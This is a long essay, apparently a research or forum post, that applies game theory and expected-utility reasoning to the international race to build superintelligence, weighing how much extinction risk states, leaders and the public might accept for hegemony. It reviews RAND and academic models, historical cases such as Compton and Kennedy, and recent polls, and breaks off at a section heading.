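*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, points out that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether racing alone beats mutual restraint. How bad losing is and who would win if both sides raced don't matter here, because nobody loses a race in either of those cases. This is easy to check in the table. A warning about life under Chinese or American domination is therefore no evidence that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, though it may be a reason to race if trust has already failed. The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Its author adds in a comment that harmony becomes possible at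 high risks if a loser's misaligned AI can cause one too, which is the case where p2 exceeds p1.

### The RAND models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division by another route. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first, with x below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

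(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game, which here has the form of a stag hunt, when c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. Mutual restraint gives each country an average of 6. If c = 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7, so it is tempted to accelerate. If c = 3, it gets only 5 and would rather keep to the baseline, as long as the other country does.

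But if the rival accelerates, a country incurs the full cost c either way, because one reckless country is enough to cause it. The country gets 6 − c by accelerating and 4 − c by not accelerating, so it accelerates however large c is. This is Tan's cancellation effect, and it appears in a paper that people cite for the opposite conclusion. The assumption that one reckless country causes the full cost also explains why Abraham and colleagues find chicken unrealistic. If two reckless countries are more dangerous than one, as in the fourth row of the table, ordinary values produce chicken.

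Tan's payoffs allow the hopeful result that neither state deploys. In the example with a prize of 100, deploying alone gives −130 and mutual restraint gives zero, so a state that trusted its rival not to deploy would not deploy either. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each expects −165. This is better than the follower's −200, so a state that expected its rival to deploy would try to deploy too. The game is therefore a stag hunt, as it is throughout the suicide region.

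The pessimistic and hopeful results differ on whether the actor's restraint can affect the rival's. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. Abraham and colleagues study a choice that both countries make at the start. The two sides disagree about whether "nobody races" is still possible, and neither is mistaken about the size of the catastrophe or how rational states are. Game theory can't settle their disagreement, which is about politics and monitoring.

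Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Meanwhile, countries earn ordinary returns from AI, which may be higher at a safe pace than at a reckless one. In the earlier case where c = 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, restraint is stable as long as countries earn at least about 0.11 more per round from it than from acceleration. If the chance is 50%, they need to earn 1 more. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant can therefore fail as AGI gets close, even if nobody's values have changed.

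Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication. Root models the United States and China in a series of games, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma in which they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

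### How bad must a catastrophe be?

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (*AI & Society*, 2016), is an early formal model of such a race. Development teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger depends on their abilities, their hostility to each other and what they know about each other's progress. Knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. In the model, however, a catastrophe is never worse than total defeat.

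Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where W is the winner's advantage. A state's expected utility is

P(win)[s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(lose)[s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C],

where s_i is the state's own safety level and s_j is its rival's. A pause has a safety level of 1, so a paused winner never causes a catastrophe. Racing has a level of 0.85, which means a 15% risk if the racer wins. The loser's safety makes no difference. A further quantity, σ, determines how much a small lead or a burst of speed improves the odds.

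Consider two equally capable states, with everything going to the winner (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time. The choices then look like this:

| Rival | Actor | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% |
| Pauses | Races | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Races | Pauses | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15% |

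If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is therefore better if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (19.5/12.3). If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, so a catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad for pausing to be better. Unlike in Tan's model, pausing does reduce the risk of catastrophe here, but only slightly when the rival is racing.

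These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. Two equal states both race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do (Trust), and above 8.9 both pause regardless (Safe Harmony).

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. Suppose one has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. Under the formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.35, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races whatever the leader does if C is below about 3.6, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and more trust would not change either choice.

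The threshold of 8.9 is sensitive to both the winner's advantage and σ. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold drops to 2.2, because a burst of speed then adds less to the chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula doesn't allow for everyone failing. A higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict.

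This also means that the mutual pause here differs from shared survival, because one of the two states still builds a safe superintelligence and dominates the other. To compare these figures with the rest of the argument, we can set catastrophe at 0 and the mutual pause at 1. A C of 1.6 then corresponds to h = 1.24 and l = 0.76, and a C of 8.9 to h = 1.05 and l = 0.95. So to pause while its rival races, a state must think that winning is at most about 5% better than an even chance of winning or losing safely. I doubt that many states competing for supremacy would meet that standard.

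Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as worse than they used to, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but we can't infer from it whether any government's C is nearer 1 or 10. The concern may reflect a higher estimate of the probability of losing control rather than a belief that the outcome would be worse. Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15% risk by their own judgement, and set it above the usual survey medians for extinction because it covers other catastrophes.

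### States that put survival first

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a hopeful conclusion by assuming defensive realism, the theory that states seek security above all and arm themselves for defense rather than conquest. They then argue against racing from the racers' own premises. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The power and speed needed for a decisive lead would also raise the danger of losing control. Even a controlled system would give the few people running it power over their own country.

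They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Two numbers in their illustrative table seem to be swapped, because as printed a state does better to cooperate even when its rival defects. With those numbers exchanged, mutual cooperation is worth 10, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least one in nine likely to do the same.

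Putting survival first does not always favour restraint, as one of their own examples shows. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If those outcomes are equally bad, building gives a 90% chance of security and abstaining gives 80%, so the United States builds. If an agreement could cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5%, abstaining would give a 95% chance of security, and the United States would hold back.

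The argument assumes that a state wants only security, which is most of what the gambler would dispute. Such a state gains little from hegemony beyond the safety it already has, so its h is close to 1, and even a small risk makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. The argument works well against people who say they want to race only for protection, but it has much less force against an actor that wants to dominate. A leader who expects to control the system personally may even count power over his own country as part of the prize.

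### What trust and detection can do

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a pause would be hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and model two firms whose progress gradually raises the risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. They note that the model may apply to states too.

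The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and a firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% if its rival stood still. As long as a month of progress carries less than a 2% risk of disaster, the firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. Once the monthly risk exceeds 2%, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

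If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither goes past that point. A firm can stop first because it knows that its rival will see this and stop as well. If news of a stop arrives too late, a firm can't count on that response, and both may rationally race until disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would ideally stop at once, they always race to ruin if they have little trust in each other. With moderate trust, they may either stop or race to ruin, and with high trust, two rational firms rarely race forever. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can do harm because it tempts each firm to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Tan has a related worry that, near the end of the race, a state that can see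 its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

How much the actor in our table must trust its rival before holding back depends on h. Assume that l = 0.3, that each side has an even chance of winning if both race, and that the risk of extinction is 40% with one racer and 60% with two. The actor compares the average results of racing and holding back. At h = 1.2, it holds back if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its rival will. At h = 1.5 it needs to be 64% sure, and at h = 1.6 it needs to be 83% sure. Above h = 1.67 it races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

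## What do the payoffs measure, and what risks have people accepted?

An actor with h = 1.5 may hold back if it trusts its rival, while an actor with h = 5 will race whatever the rival does, so it matters a great deal what h measures. Suppose someone claims that hegemony is worth 100 times as much as shared survival, with extinction at zero. By the threshold formula, an actor with h = 100 accepts any extinction risk below 99%. The claim could describe which gambles the actor would take, or it could be a judgement about how good hegemony really is. Only the judgement could give anyone a reason to gamble, and it would need another premise to do so.

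### Utility as a record of choices

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern foundation in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from a person's preferences between gambles, not from amounts of happiness or power, and assumed that those preferences meet some conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
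- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles never reverses the preference between them.

They proved that we can then give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

An adviser could find a leader's h by offering him hypothetical choices between certain shared survival and a gamble that ends in either hegemony or extinction. If he takes the gamble at a 10% extinction risk, refuses it at 90% and is indifferent at 50%, then 0.5 × h = 1 and h = 2. If he is instead indifferent at 99%, h = 100.

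On this reading, "hegemony is worth 100 times survival" just means that he would accept any risk up to 99%, so it can't also be the reason why he should. An adviser who told him to accept a 95% risk because his h is 100 would be telling him to accept it because he is willing to accept it.

We can still use the number to check whether his preferences are consistent. Suppose he has h = 2, and considers guaranteed subordination as good as a 30% chance of shared survival and a 70% chance of extinction, so l = 0.3. He should then also consider subordination as good as a 15% chance of hegemony and an 85% chance of extinction, since 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. If he doesn't, his preferences violate one of the conditions. But preferences can pass every test of this kind and still be monstrous.

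### Utility as a measure of value

Now suppose the leader means that hegemony is 100 times as good by a measure that doesn't involve gambles, such as the resources his state would control or the wellbeing of everyone who would ever live under its rule. Call this quantity value. To base a decision on value, he must also assume that people should be risk-neutral about it, so that a 1% chance of 100 units is exactly as good as one unit for certain. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of premise Bernoulli's hypothesis.

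The premise makes a large difference. These three actors agree that hegemony has 100 times the value of shared survival:

| How utility depends on value (v) | Utility of hegemony | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| v | 100 | 99% |
| √v | 10 | 90% |
| log₂(1 + v) | 6.7 | 85% |

All of them maximise expected utility and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The most cautious requires at least a 15% chance of survival, while the risk-neutral one requires only 1%.

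The argument for gambling often switches from value to utility without anyone noticing. A strategist points to the resources at stake and says that hegemony is 100 times as good as shared survival. He then says that rational people maximise expected utility, so a rational leader must accept a 98% risk. But the 100 measures value, while the expected-utility theorem concerns numbers derived from a person's choices, and it doesn't imply that the two are equal. A leader can therefore agree that hegemony is 100 times as valuable and still refuse the gamble without making a logical error.

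The usual defence of risk neutrality, that wins and losses average out over many gambles, works for an insurer covering a million houses but not for extinction, because nobody is left to take the next gamble. Someone who takes a 50% risk ten times has about one chance in a thousand of surviving them all.

A better defence is that a proper measure of value already includes everything that matters about an outcome, such as a second planet's worth of resources being less useful than the first. A cautious actor would then give up value on average and get nothing in return. This is a serious argument, but it makes the claim that hegemony is 100 times as good much harder to establish, because counting resources or territory is no longer enough.

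Other defenders say that value has no scale apart from people's choices between gambles. This makes the premise true by definition, but it also makes the argument circular again.

### Whose payoff is it?

So far, "the actor" has meant either a government or a leader, as if the difference didn't matter. Suppose an attempt at hegemony carries a 30% risk of extinction and faces no rival, and everyone assigns a payoff of 0 to extinction and 1 to shared survival.

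| Person | Utility if the attempt succeeds | Expected utility of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 3 | 2.1 |
| A citizen of the leader's state | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Someone in any other country | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The leader makes the attempt. A citizen who gains a little from living in the dominant country would accept at most about a 9% risk of extinction. Foreigners would be subordinate to the leader, so they would refuse even if the AI were perfectly safe.

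If 5% of humanity lives in the leader's state, the attempt is worth about 0.44 to the average person, a loss of 0.56. We can add up people's utilities only if we assume that the difference between extinction and survival counts equally for everyone, which the theorem does not establish. On that assumption, the leader gains 1.1 units while eight billion people lose about 4.5 billion units in total. The gamble is good for humanity only if the leader's interests count roughly four billion times as much as anyone else's.

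If a leader cares mainly about himself, his age also affects how much risk he will accept. An old leader might expect ten more years of life if nobody builds superintelligence, but hope that his own superintelligence would keep him alive for another hundred. Measured in years of his own life, h = 100/10 = 10, and his critical risk is 90%. A twenty-year-old who expected sixty more years and had the same hope would have a critical risk of 40%. The old leader accepts more risk because he has fewer years to lose, but extinction would take sixty expected years from the twenty-year-old whichever of them decided.

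The best reply on the leader's behalf is that he would rule well. If his superintelligence cured diseases and ended wars, hegemony might be worth more than 1 to foreigners too, and humanity as a whole might accept some risk for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly considers how much existential risk a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. But such a planner counts everybody's gains, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, in which case even citizens of the winning state might have an h below 1.

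Those who bear the risk have usually not agreed to it either. During the Second World War, Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first artificial nuclear reactor, under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. His superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Compton deliberately did not tell the university's president. He later explained that the president would have had to refuse for the sake of the university's welfare.

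Governments can't get everyone's consent to every risk, so they build dams and power stations that might kill people who voted against them. But the people at risk usually get some of the electricity, and survivors can claim compensation or vote the government out. None of this applies to a foreigner killed by another country's superintelligence.

If several actors could take the gamble, caution among most of them may not prevent it. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If nine leaders have a critical risk of 5% and the tenth has one of 60%, humanity faces whatever risk the tenth accepts.

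### When defeat seems worse than extinction

Some people place extinction above subordination, which makes l negative. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" is familiar evidence of this, but most people who used it probably meant something weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, says the slogan meant that losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war. Someone can believe this with l well above zero. Suppose they must choose between certain subordination and a gamble with an 80% chance of shared survival and a 20% chance of extinction. The gamble is worth 0.8, so anyone with l = 0.7 will take it, even though they think life under a rival is much closer to ordinary survival than to extinction.

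People can also use the slogan to express a willingness to die for a cause. But someone who dies resisting a tyrant may leave other people freer, while extinction would leave nobody to benefit.

Taking a negative l literally has strange consequences. Suppose l = −1, and the actor holds back while its rival races. If the rival's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, holding back is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. If the chance is 90%, holding back is worth −0.1. The actor should therefore hope that its rival's AI is as dangerous as possible, and might sabotage the rival's safety research. If the rival won anyway, the actor would want humanity wiped out, including its own children. Few Cold War politicians can have believed this about communism. A negative l is more plausible for a regime that kept most of humanity in torment with no hope of escape, but such a regime is much worse than the rivals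 leaders usually have in mind.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the Cold War choice in *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), from the standpoint of what is best for humanity. In his account, a superpower that gave up its nuclear deterrent was more likely to be dominated by its rival than one that kept it was to end up in a nuclear war, but nuclear war would be the greater disaster. He still concluded that deterrence was permissible, even though he ranked the two outcomes in the opposite order from the literal slogan.

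He reached this conclusion with a rule that favors the option least likely to lead to either disaster. Under that rule, the superpower should keep its deterrent if Soviet domination would be more likely without it than war would be with it. He did not multiply utilities by probabilities because he thought expected utility could not very plausibly be applied to such a choice.

Kavka's principle favours restraint in AI if the rival will also hold back, because mutual restraint avoids both extinction and subordination. If the rival will race regardless, holding back is certain to end in one or the other. The principle then favours racing, because racing with a 60% extinction risk and an even chance of winning gives a 20% chance of avoiding both.

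That advice looks sensible only if the two disasters are about equally bad. If an actor has l = 0.9 and its rival's AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, following the advice would mean giving up an 80% chance of a tolerable defeat and tripling the risk of extinction. Kavka's principle therefore seems a poor guide to a race against a rival whose rule would be tolerable.

### If extinction is infinitely bad

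Many people feel that no prize could justify any chance of human extinction. The obvious way to express this is to set X at minus infinity instead of zero. Any act with even the smallest chance of extinction then has an expected utility of minus infinity.

If extinction has a utility of minus infinity, then racing has an expected utility of minus infinity, but so does every alternative, because holding back also carries some risk of extinction. Holding back and racing are then equally bad, as are a 1% risk and a 99% risk, so the actor has no guidance. The infinite value also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixtures, because no gamble between hegemony and extinction could be exactly as good as shared survival, however small the chance of extinction.

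One repair is to rank options by extinction risk alone and consider everything else only to break ties. This favours a 1% risk over a 99% risk, but it would also require humanity to accept any amount of poverty, disease and tyranny if that cut the risk by even a trillionth of a percentage point.

Treating extinction as a very large finite loss works better than treating it as an infinite one. If extinction is a million times as bad as hegemony is good, both measured from shared survival, R is 1.000001 and the critical risk is about one in a million. The actor then refuses every AI gamble anyone has seriously proposed, but can still choose sensibly between two dangerous options.

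Physicists have argued about how small such a risk should be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, the limit still allowed for an average of 120 deaths. He argued that, to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, the risk should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if the lives of future generations counted for nothing.

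The collider figures were upper limits, not estimates, and physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far smaller or zero. Neither point applies to estimates of AI risk. An extinction risk of 1% a year would be ten trillion times Kent's limit.

### Compton's three in a million

Compton also reportedly set the best-known limit on the risk of ending the world. Scientists on the atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans and burn up the planet. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped if the chance of this had been more than three in a million. He also told her that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

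To convert the limit into a payoff ratio, assume that stopping would have meant certain Nazi rule and that going ahead would have meant an Allied victory, unless the air caught fire. Victory then takes the place of hegemony in the formula, and Nazi rule takes the place of shared survival. A critical risk of 0.000003 gives

R = 1/(1 − 0.000003) ≈ 1.000003.

Relative to victory, the loss from extinction was therefore about 333,000 times the loss from Nazi rule. On a scale where extinction is 0 and an ordinary free life for humanity is 1, life under the Nazis would be worth 0.999997. If stopping would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by only ten percentage points, Nazi rule would be worth 0.99997, because Compton would have been accepting the same risk to avoid a smaller danger. Either value is very far from "Better dead than Red."

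These figures are too doubtful to rely on. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought that Compton had made up the three in a million "off the top of his head", Kent reports. The scientists' own analysis gave no probability, and Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. He also believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and Nautilus notes that many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. However, Kent points out that Compton never seems to have corrected the story, even though it made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. By the first test, in July 1945, Germany had already surrendered, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative.

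Hitler heard of the same fear in 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on without end, and got no clear answer. Speer later wrote that Hitler was plainly not delighted that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. A person who wants to rule the world has a reason of his own to want it to survive. But we can't infer a critical risk from this story, because the fear did not decide the fate of the German bomb, which the scientists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war.

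### Kennedy's odds and the nuclear monopoly

Decisions about nuclear war seem like better evidence because leaders actually made them. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, reported that Kennedy put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. At face value, an actor that accepts those odds has an R of at least 1.5 to 2.

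The conversion isn't fair, because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, not the chance of human extinction. His figure also described the whole crisis rather than the danger added by his choice of a naval blockade, which was less aggressive than the air strikes some of his advisers wanted. If he thought accepting the missiles would also have made war likely later, he was choosing between two risks. He also gave the odds afterwards, when he had some reason to exaggerate the danger.

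By contrast, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to conquer the Soviet Union or to force it to give up its own bomb project. But American leaders had reasons to hold back even if they saw great value in world dominance: the United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and nobody could be sure that an attack would succeed.

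Those doubts alone could explain the restraint. Suppose h = 4, the chance of success is 20%, and a failed war is worth 0.2. Even with no risk of extinction, an attack is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96, which is less than the 1 from holding back. The Americans may also have thought it wrong to start such a war, and voters were tired of fighting. A superintelligence that seemed able to win quickly and without bloodshed would remove most of these obstacles without changing h, so the restraint of the 1940s is only mildly reassuring.

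In the early 1960s, Gallup also asked Americans to choose between an all-out nuclear war and living under communism, and a large majority chose war. Taken literally, their answers rank communist rule below nuclear war, but they don't show that it ranked below extinction, since many respondents may have expected themselves or their country to survive. The question offered two certain outcomes, so the answers don't give a critical risk, which is a probability. Some respondents may also have chosen war to sound brave, since their answer had no consequences.

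### AI leaders who name a risk and keep building

*The Economics of p(doom)* observes that leaders of AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% and stay firmly on the path of development. Converting some well-known figures would give the following:

| Person | Stated risk | R must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | 1.11 |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | 1.25 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | 1.33 |

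None of these conversions is fair as it stands. Amodei's figure includes outcomes short of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which also includes such outcomes. The prize differs too, because a company might want profits, medical advances or influence over how others build AI, rather than dominance over the world.

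The biggest problem is that most of the stated risk would remain whatever one company decided. Suppose Amodei thought the risk would be 25% if Anthropic continued and 24% if it stopped, because others would go on. The required ratio would then be 0.76/0.75, or about 1.01. If he thought Anthropic made the whole field safer, and the risk would rise to 26% without it, the company should continue even if he would slightly prefer a world in which nobody built superintelligence.

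Outsiders can't easily check such a belief, and it is convenient for somebody who wants to build the technology anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that Hubinger publicly backed him and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A few days later Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). All this is consistent with a low critical risk and a belief that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but also with a high critical risk.

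### What the public will accept

Recent surveys show considerable fear of AI and a strong preference for caution. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% preferred some form of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had a similar headline finding, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

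This doesn't show that the public has a low h, since even people who are willing to gamble can gain from doing safety research first. To distinguish them from cautious people, a survey has to attach a downside to choosing safety.

A Politico poll that the firm Public First ran online in mid-September comes closer. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) writes that most Americans accept the industry's warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The detailed figures here come second-hand from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik reports that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% were willing to take risks for an American lead.

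So more Americans chose safety than the lead, though not by much. We can't convert these answers into payoff ratios, because a lead in AI is much less than hegemony, falling behind is much less than subordination, and the 37% did not say how large a risk they had in mind. Someone who would take a small risk for an American lead might refuse a large one. In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 15% thought the risk was small.

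People can also believe in a risk without accepting it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their top two issues. The title overstates this result. Voters may leave AI off a list of two because the danger seems distant, or because no candidate offers to do anything about it, and still be horrified at the idea of anyone deliberately running that risk.

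A survey could measure critical risk directly by asking people the highest chance of extinction they would accept in an attempt that would give their country lasting world dominance if humanity survived. It would need a separate question about an attempt by a rival, and would need to state whether holding back was safe. People handle small probabilities badly, so an answer of one in a thousand might mean little more than "hardly any".

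The public won't make the decision, though. The people who might are closer to the players in RAND exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised an American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and that an American company claimed to have reached it already. Those who played down threats to humanity compared with the threat of falling behind China favoured speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The first group may have valued winning more (a higher h) or may simply have thought disaster less likely (a lower p), and an outsider couldn't tell which from their advice alone.

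## Does permanence make the prize vast?

Permanence may not make h very large, because h compares hegemony with shared survival, and a shared world might also last for millions of years. People who think h is very large often give permanence as the reason. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might govern for millions of years, which makes the prize look enormous compared with anything a leader could win today.

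### Yearly value and the chance of ending

Suppose an outcome is worth v in each year that it lasts, and has the same chance, d, of ending each year, after which it is worth nothing. Its expected total value is

v + v(1 − d) + v(1 − d)² + … = v/d.

An outcome worth 1 a year with a 0.1% chance of ending each year lasts 1/0.001 = 1,000 years on average, so it is worth 1,000 in total. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses nearly the same formula with centuries instead of years. By his formula, the future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life if the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

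With extinction at zero, the payoff ratio is hegemony's total divided by shared survival's total:

R = (v_H/d_H)/(v_S/d_S) = (v_H/v_S) × (d_S/d_H).

In the table below, hegemony is worth 4 a year and shared survival 1 a year.

| Yearly chance that hegemony ends | Yearly chance that shared survival ends | Total for hegemony | Total for shared survival | R | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
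| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 400,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,000 | 100 | 40 | 97.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 400 | 1,000 | 0.4 | none |

Both outcomes last a hundred times longer in the second row than in the first, but R is the same. R rises to 40 only when hegemony lasts ten times longer than the shared world. If hegemony is more fragile than the shared world, as in the last row, the actor should refuse hegemony even if the AI is perfectly safe.

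The table assumes that hegemony ends in disaster, but it might instead collapse back into a shared world. Suppose the chance of that collapse is 1% a year, and humanity's chance of dying out is 0.1% a year in either case. Hegemony is then worth about 1,270, so R is 1.27 and the critical risk is 21%. Ruling out the collapse raises R to 4. Permanence therefore matters a good deal to an actor comparing a lasting hegemony with a brief one, but it can't raise R above the ratio of the yearly values unless hegemony also lowers humanity's yearly chance of dying out.

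If the future grows more valuable over time, any difference in safety matters more. Thorstad considers a future whose value rises steadily, so that the hundredth period is worth a hundred times the first. The total is then roughly v/d² instead of v/d. R is still 4 if the yearly risks are equal, but a tenfold difference in risk now makes R 400 instead of 40.

### Would a hegemon make humanity safer?

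The case for a large difference is that a single power could prevent later catastrophes. If ten states each had a 0.1% chance every year of causing human extinction through a war, an engineered plague or a careless AI project, the total risk would be about 1% a year. If one of those states ruled the world and was no more careless than before, the risk would fall to 0.1% a year, which gives the R of 40 in the table. A world ruler could also watch for people building weapons of mass destruction, and would want to, since such weapons could threaten its own rule.

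This argument works only if the hegemon becomes very safe and the shared world stays dangerous, and both are doubtful. Thorstad examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall very low. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the hypothesis requires the dangerous period to last less than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards to stay below 1% a century, or about 0.01% a year. Thorstad considers three arguments that this will happen and finds them unconvincing.

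A hegemon would also keep running and replacing powerful AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the dangers of AI do not all come at once, so a safe first system does not guarantee that later ones will be safe. And if one government ran everything, a serious mistake could affect everyone.

A shared world might become safer too. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the AI research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that countries could build AI systems to enforce treaties between them, if each could verify what the others' systems were designed to do. If such treaties cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, R would fall from 40 to 8.

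An actor that is unsure how dangerous the shared world is should average the totals before calculating R. Suppose it thinks yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. The value of shared survival is then 100 or 1,000, which averages to 550, so R is 4,000/550, or about 7.3. Averaging the ratios of 40 and 4 would wrongly give 22.

The safer possibility counts for more because it includes many more years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year for extinction risk. Yew-Kwang Ng thought this figure was at least ten times too high, and someone who finds both views equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's. Uncertainty about how long a shared world would last is therefore a reason to value it more.

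### The resources of space

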